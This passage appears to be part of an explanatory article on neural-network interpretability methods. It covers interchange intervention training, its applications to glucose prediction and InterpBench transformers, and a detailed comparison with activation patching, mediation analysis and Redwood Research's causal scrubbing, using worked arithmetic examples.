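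For a BERT classifier, the error in the predicted change fell to 0.45, from 0.74 for the best earlier method. An older method trained with the same edited reviews still had an error of 0.73, so the extra data alone does not explain the gain. However, a simpler proxy that receives the change as an extra word in its input also reached 0.45. IIT's main benefit here is localising the concepts. When the researchers traced the rating back through the "noise" neurons, the word "loud" stood out, as it should. For the "service" neurons, "friendly" and "waiter" stood out, but so did "delicious".

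### Medical knowledge and written explanations

Later researchers tried IIT with more complicated sources of knowledge. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction*, Esponera and Cinà (2025) used a simulator of the body's glucose and insulin as the algorithm. They built a network with one module for each of the simulator's 13 state variables and trained it to predict blood sugar after breakfast in people with type 1 diabetes.

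The simulator has feedback loops and runs through many time steps, so they first simplified it into a single step without loops. With this version, IIT gave a lower average error than standard training at 30, 45, 60 and 120 minutes on 30 virtual patients. The results of the two methods overlapped, and the sample was too small for a significance test. When they kept the loops in the simulator, none of the four network designs they tried improved on every measure at every time. The best of these also had larger errors than leading models in earlier studies, although the test patients differed.

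Esponera and Cinà warn that IIT trains a network to follow a causal model whether or not the model is correct. A high IIA shows that the network follows the simulator, but the simulator may be wrong about the patient. IIT does help to locate problems in the training. In this case, the loss was highest in the modules for glucose in the blood, in the tissues and under the skin, where the network followed the simulator least well.

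*CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) used IIT to train a language model to explain classifiers that take both images and text, such as a detector of offensive memes. A copy of the classifier's final part receives a numerical summary of the explanation, and an IIT loss trains this copy to respond to swaps as the original does. Adding this loss and a penalty for differences between the copy's weights and the original's usually made the explainer imitate the classifier better. But the swaps test the copy's predictions and do not directly check whether the explanations users read are true. The language model learned to write these from human explanations, because no record of the classifier's actual reasons exists.

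### Networks with a known answer

To check the results of interpretability methods, researchers need networks whose workings they already know. The tool Tracr can compile a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. But most of the resulting weights are zero, unlike in trained networks. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore used the compiled networks as the algorithms and trained more realistic transformers to implement them.

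Ordinary IIT turned out insufficient, because it never swaps neurons outside the alignment. Suppose the algorithm computes 3x + 2, and a network adds three neurons that hold 3x, x and 2 − x. If we align the algorithm's variable 3x with the first neuron, every swap succeeds, since the other two neurons always add up to 2. But swapping either of those two alone can change the output. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 4, swapping the second neuron's value changes the answer from 5 to 8, although it has no role in the algorithm.

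Strict IIT adds a loss for such cases:

L_strict(θ) = Σ Loss( y_b, IntInv(N_θ, b, s, U) )

Here y_b is the correct answer for the base input, and U is a part of the network outside the alignment, so swapping U should not change the output. Gupta and colleagues trained transformers for 16 programs with and without this loss. All reached 100% IIA on the validation data, but swaps outside the alignment often changed the output of the networks trained with ordinary IIT. Strict IIT largely removed these effects.

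It does not remove every contribution from the unaligned parts, which can still add a constant to the output and may behave differently on inputs unlike those in training. When the researchers set the activations of these parts to zero instead of swapping them, some affected the output. This might mean the networks do not implement the intended algorithms perfectly, though many researchers consider zeroing activations an unreliable test.

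InterpBench, a set of 86 small transformers, most of which carry out a single short program, has become a common testing ground. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses strict IIT to build networks with two to six layers that all implement the same program. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to explain what 163 components do in 84 InterpBench networks. The best agent chose the right category for 79% of the components, and another correctly described the overall task of 83% of the networks. The agents' mistakes came more often from testing hypotheses badly than from proposing bad ones.

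Training such networks is still unreliable. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) applied strict IIT to 30 more programs to get training data for a method that finds the important connections in a network. Only 8 of the 30 passed the paper's check that the new network reproduced the original.

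## How does the framework relate to activation patching and causal scrubbing?

Many interpretability researchers copy activations from one run of a network into another, which is usually called activation patching. An interchange intervention on a network is one of these patches. Geiger's group added an algorithm that predicts the result. In the addition network, if patching L1 changes the answer at all, that shows L1 matters, but it supports the hypothesis only if the answer changes to the number the algorithm predicts.

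The terms "activation patching" and "interchange intervention" overlap. In their 2025 theory paper, Geiger and colleagues point out that some researchers use "activation patching" only for swapping activations between runs, while others also use it for setting activations to zero or changing them in arbitrary ways. They suggest using "activation patching" for any intervention on a network's hidden activations and "interchange intervention" for the swap, which researchers can also perform on a program.

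### Mediation, noise and paths

Vig and colleagues (2020) applied causal mediation analysis to neural networks. This method measures how much of an input's effect on the output passes through a particular part of the system, called the mediator.

In the addition network, changing the input from (1, 2, 3) to (4, 5, 6) raises the answer from 6 to 15, a total effect of 9. To find the effect that passes through L1, we keep the old input but give L1 its value from the new one. The answer is 12, so the indirect effect is 6. To find the effect that bypasses L1, we use the new input but hold L1 at its old value. The answer is 3 + 6 = 9, so the direct effect is 3. The two effects add up to the total here because the network only adds, but in a nonlinear network they may not.

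Geiger and colleagues treat mediation as a special case of causal abstraction. The high-level model is a causal chain from input to mediator to output. If the indirect effect always equals the total effect, the chain is a correct abstraction of the network. Otherwise, the model also needs a direct arrow from input to output. L1 and L2 together pass this test, but L1 alone does not. They would also pass if L1 held y + z and L2 held x, since the chain does not specify what the mediator represents.

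*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of the field, takes mediation as the foundation instead. It argues that researchers often discuss mechanisms without defining the basic causal units in them, and proposes organising the field around the choice of mediator.

Meng and colleagues (2022) used a different kind of patch, causal tracing, to look for where the language model GPT-2 stores facts. They disrupted the network with random noise, then restored the original activations at one location after another to see which ones brought back the right answer.

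Path patching acts on the connections between parts of a network. Wang and colleagues (2022) used it to study how GPT-2 identifies who receives something in a sentence. Suppose a neuron h holds x + y and feeds two later neurons, u = h + z and v = h, and the network outputs u + v. On the base input (1, 2, 3), h is 3, u is 6, v is 3, and the output is 9. Replacing h with 9, its value on the input (4, 5, 6), raises u to 12, v to 9, and the output to 21.

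To isolate the path through u, we first run the base input with h fixed at 9 and record that u becomes 12. We then run the base input again, leaving h at 3 but fixing u at 12. The output is 12 + 3 = 15, so 6 points of the 12-point increase came through u. Geiger and colleagues call this a recursive interchange intervention, because the activation copied into the second run comes from a run that already included an intervention.

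### How causal scrubbing works

In late 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Causal Scrubbing*, which describes a test for whole hypotheses. It begins with the complaint that researchers had been devising a new check for each explanation, which required a lot of judgment and would be hard to do for larger models. The team wanted a procedure that derives the experiment mechanically from the hypothesis.

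A hypothesis consists of a graph of the network's computation, a simpler graph that interprets it, and a correspondence between their nodes. For the addition network, the simpler graph is the program, and the correspondence matches S1 with L1 and w with L2. The hypothesis implies that two inputs with the same x + y are interchangeable at L1, and that any part of the network without a counterpart in the program can be replaced freely, but it does not specify how activations encode a sum.

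Causal scrubbing makes all these replacements together, working backwards from the output. Suppose the reference input is (1, 2, 3). For L1, we draw another input whose first two digits add to 3, such as (0, 3, 8). For L2, we draw one whose third digit is 3, such as (7, 7, 3). Then we do the same one level down. According to the program, L1 depends only on x and y, so we compute it with x = 0 and y = 3 but take z from a random input. We compute L2 with z = 3 and take x and y from a random input. Any neurons outside the correspondence also get their activations from random inputs. If the hypothesis is right, L1 and L2 still each encode 3, and the network still outputs 6.

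In this run, x has one value on its way to L1 and another on its way to L2. Redwood calls this "treeifying" the network, which means expanding it into a tree with a separate copy of the input for each path to the output.

The replacement activations come from real inputs because other kinds can mislead. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* imagines a network that normally relies on two modules but has learned to use a third when the second is switched off. If we set the second module to zero, the third takes over and the second looks irrelevant. If we instead give the second module activations from another input, the third stays off and performance falls. Redwood also objects to the noise used in causal tracing. It can push the network into states it would not normally enter, or have no effect where the activations are much larger than the noise.

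After many scrubbed runs, the researchers compare the average loss with the network's ordinary loss. They report

loss recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_network)

where L_network is the ordinary loss and L_shuffled is the loss after randomly reassigning the correct labels among the examples. A score of 100% means that scrubbing did not change the average loss. Scores can also be negative or exceed 100%.

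Redwood first tried causal scrubbing on a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. Its hypothesis was that two attention heads (components that move information between positions) check whether the string starts with "(" and has equal numbers of each symbol, and that a third head checks that no prefix or suffix breaks the nesting. The hypothesis recovered 88% of the loss when it included an account of how the first two heads get their information, 84% when it included an account of the third head instead, and 72% when it included both. The most detailed version combined up to 51 inputs in a single run, so it had many more ways to fail.

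They also studied induction, in which a model continues a repeated pattern by finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicting the word that followed it. A simple version of this explanation recovered only 35% of the loss in a two-layer model. An expanded version, in which the model matches three consecutive tokens (words or parts of words) instead of one and information also travels by other routes, recovered 86%.

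It is hard to tell how good an explanation is from a score of 72% or 86%. A few months later, a member of the team wrote in the comments, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." Buck Shlegeris, a coauthor, later described the project's main contribution as negative results about interpretability, which helped persuade the team to leave the field. He still considered the score the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers. Another commenter reported that explanations of small networks for modular arithmetic had held up well under scrubbing.

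### When the two tests disagree

On the base input (1, 2, 3), causal scrubbing replaces the activation hypothesized to encode x + y only with activations from inputs where x + y is also 3, and checks that the answer stays 6. This rules out taking the activation from (4, 5, 6), which should change the answer to 12.

This check is weak on its own, because the answer also stays 6 if L1 has no influence. Scrubbing can still detect the mistake, because it also replaces everything outside the hypothesis. If another neuron produces the answer, its activation now comes from a random input, so the answer will usually be wrong.

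When the dataset contains every combination of digits, scrubbing can recreate the interchange intervention. We start from (4, 5, 3), whose answer is 12, and take L1's value from (4, 5, 6) and L2's value from (1, 2, 3). L1 now represents 9 and L2 represents 3, as after the interchange intervention, and the network must again answer 12.

The tests give different results when the data lack such inputs. Suppose the third digit is always the sum of the first two, as in (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 9). A network could then ignore z and double x + y. The hypothesis that the network adds L1 and L2 is false, but it passes scrubbing because, on (1, 2, 3), every permitted replacement leaves L1 representing 3 and the network returns 6. An interchange intervention can show the hypothesis is false. If we copy L1 from (4, 5, 9) into the run on (1, 2, 3), the program returns 9 + 3 = 12, but the network returns 18.

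Redwood Research acknowledges that its test cannot distinguish features that always occur together in the data, but this restriction is deliberate. The appendix proves that scrubbing makes the replacements as random as possible while preserving the joint distribution of inputs to each step of the interpretation. One defender of the method sees this as an advantage over Geiger's approach, because it settles which interventions a researcher should use to judge a hypothesis. A researcher who only wants to know how the doubling network handles the data it receives would be wrong to expect it to add z. But the failed interchange intervention is more useful for predicting the network's answers to new inputs.

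Scrubbing also needs a second input with exactly the same value for the variable. Redwood gives the example of a hypothesis about a particular first name and surname at several exact positions in a text, which may have only one match on the web. An interchange intervention can use any source input, because the algorithm recalculates the answer. But the researcher needs an algorithm whose answer can be compared with the network's. Scrubbing compares the network only with itself, so it can test a less complete interpretation.

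An uninformative hypothesis can also pass this comparison. Suppose the hypothesis is that L1 and L2 each store all three digits, and that the network adds the digits stored at L1. Scrubbing can then replace activations only with those from an identical input, so nothing changes and the score is perfect. An interchange intervention that replaces L1's activation with the one from source (4, 5, 6) reveals the error, because the hypothesis predicts 15 but the network outputs 12. Redwood intended scrubbing to measure whether an explanation is faithful, and leaves it to researchers to prefer more specific explanations.

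Causal scrubbing also averages the loss over inputs, whereas interchange intervention accuracy checks each pair of inputs separately. If scrubbing raises the loss on one input from 0.2 to 0.8 and lowers it on another from 0.8 to 0.2, the average stays at 0.5. Redwood chose averages because comparing individual outputs would require explaining the network's noise as well as its successes. But *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* warns that a wrong hypothesis can reach a loss similar to the network's when the network itself performs poorly. A hypothesis may also score too well if it omits components that work against the right answer, since scrubbing removes their harmful effect.

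In other cases, scrubbing is stricter. It rejects the false account of the five-circuit majority vote that passes when researchers swap one variable at a time. Suppose the inputs are 1, 7 and 18, each equally likely, and the network answers "yes" only to 7. When the reference input is 7, the two circuits that supposedly check for "at least 5" can each receive activations from 7 or 18, and the two that supposedly check for "at most 10" can each receive them from 7 or 1. Each of these four circuits has an even chance of voting "no", so the majority votes "yes" with probability 11/16. The answer for 1 and 18 is still "no". Scrubbing therefore reduces the share of "yes" answers from 1/3 to 11/48, or about 23%.

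Treeification allows combinations of inputs that swaps in the original network cannot produce, even swaps of several variables at once. Suppose the input feeds B and C, B also feeds C, and both feed the output. If we replace B and C with their values from two source inputs, those two inputs completely determine the output. The tree has three paths (through B, through C, and through B and then C), and each can start from a different input. A network might pass every test that uses ordinary swaps and still fail on one of these combinations.

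The number of paths can grow exponentially with depth. If each of 20 layers has two nodes, and each node receives input from both nodes in the layer below, there are over a million paths. Redwood confirmed in the comments on its post that the running time can be exponential in the size of the interpretation. An ordinary interchange intervention needs only one pass through each model once the source activations are available.

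The same defender disputed that treeification makes the test stricter and said instead that it makes hypotheses more expressive. A researcher can propose, for example, that one attention head matters only through its effect on a particular later head. Redwood also encourages researchers to rewrite the network's graph, perhaps by splitting an activation into a relevant subspace and a remainder. The objection is that a hypothesis may no longer make a precise claim about the original computation if any rewrite with the same outputs is allowed.

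### One idea or two?

In a comment on Redwood's post, a reader said that causal scrubbing seemed very similar to the Stanford group's work. The reply was that causal scrubbing is "a pretty different algorithm" but addresses a related problem. Another commenter, who was developing a third method, thought the two were more alike than that. In both methods, an explanation is a graph mapped onto the network, and researchers use it to predict what activation swaps will do, then perform the swaps to check.

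This commenter listed four differences, including the number of simultaneous swaps, and regarded them all as variations on one idea. The Stanford group's January 2023 paper then removed the difference in the number of swaps. The commenter later decided that the list had understated the importance of treeification and of the fact that scrubbing never compares the network's output with the algorithm's. It remained unclear how often the two methods would disagree in practice.

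Redwood's post names the study of indirect objects in GPT-2 as a strong inspiration but does not cite Geiger's papers. An earlier draft, *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, discusses that study and causal tracing in its related work section, but not Geiger's papers.

In 2023, Stephen Casper argued in *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research* that safety researchers engaged too little with outside work and sometimes reinvented it under new names. A commenter suggested causal scrubbing as another possible example and quoted the Stanford AI Lab post. One of Redwood's authors replied that the team knew Geiger's work well and thought it differed in important ways, but had forgotten to cite it.

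The 2025 theory paper brings causal scrubbing into the framework, but not as a test of the proposed algorithm's causal structure. Geiger and colleagues observe that scrubbing uses the algorithm only to select which inputs may supply activations. Researchers never intervene on the algorithm, so they do not match its interventions with the network's. The paper therefore represents scrubbing using a separate model with three variables: the input, the output, and whether scrubbing has taken place. The score measures how often scrubbing leaves the network's behaviour intact.
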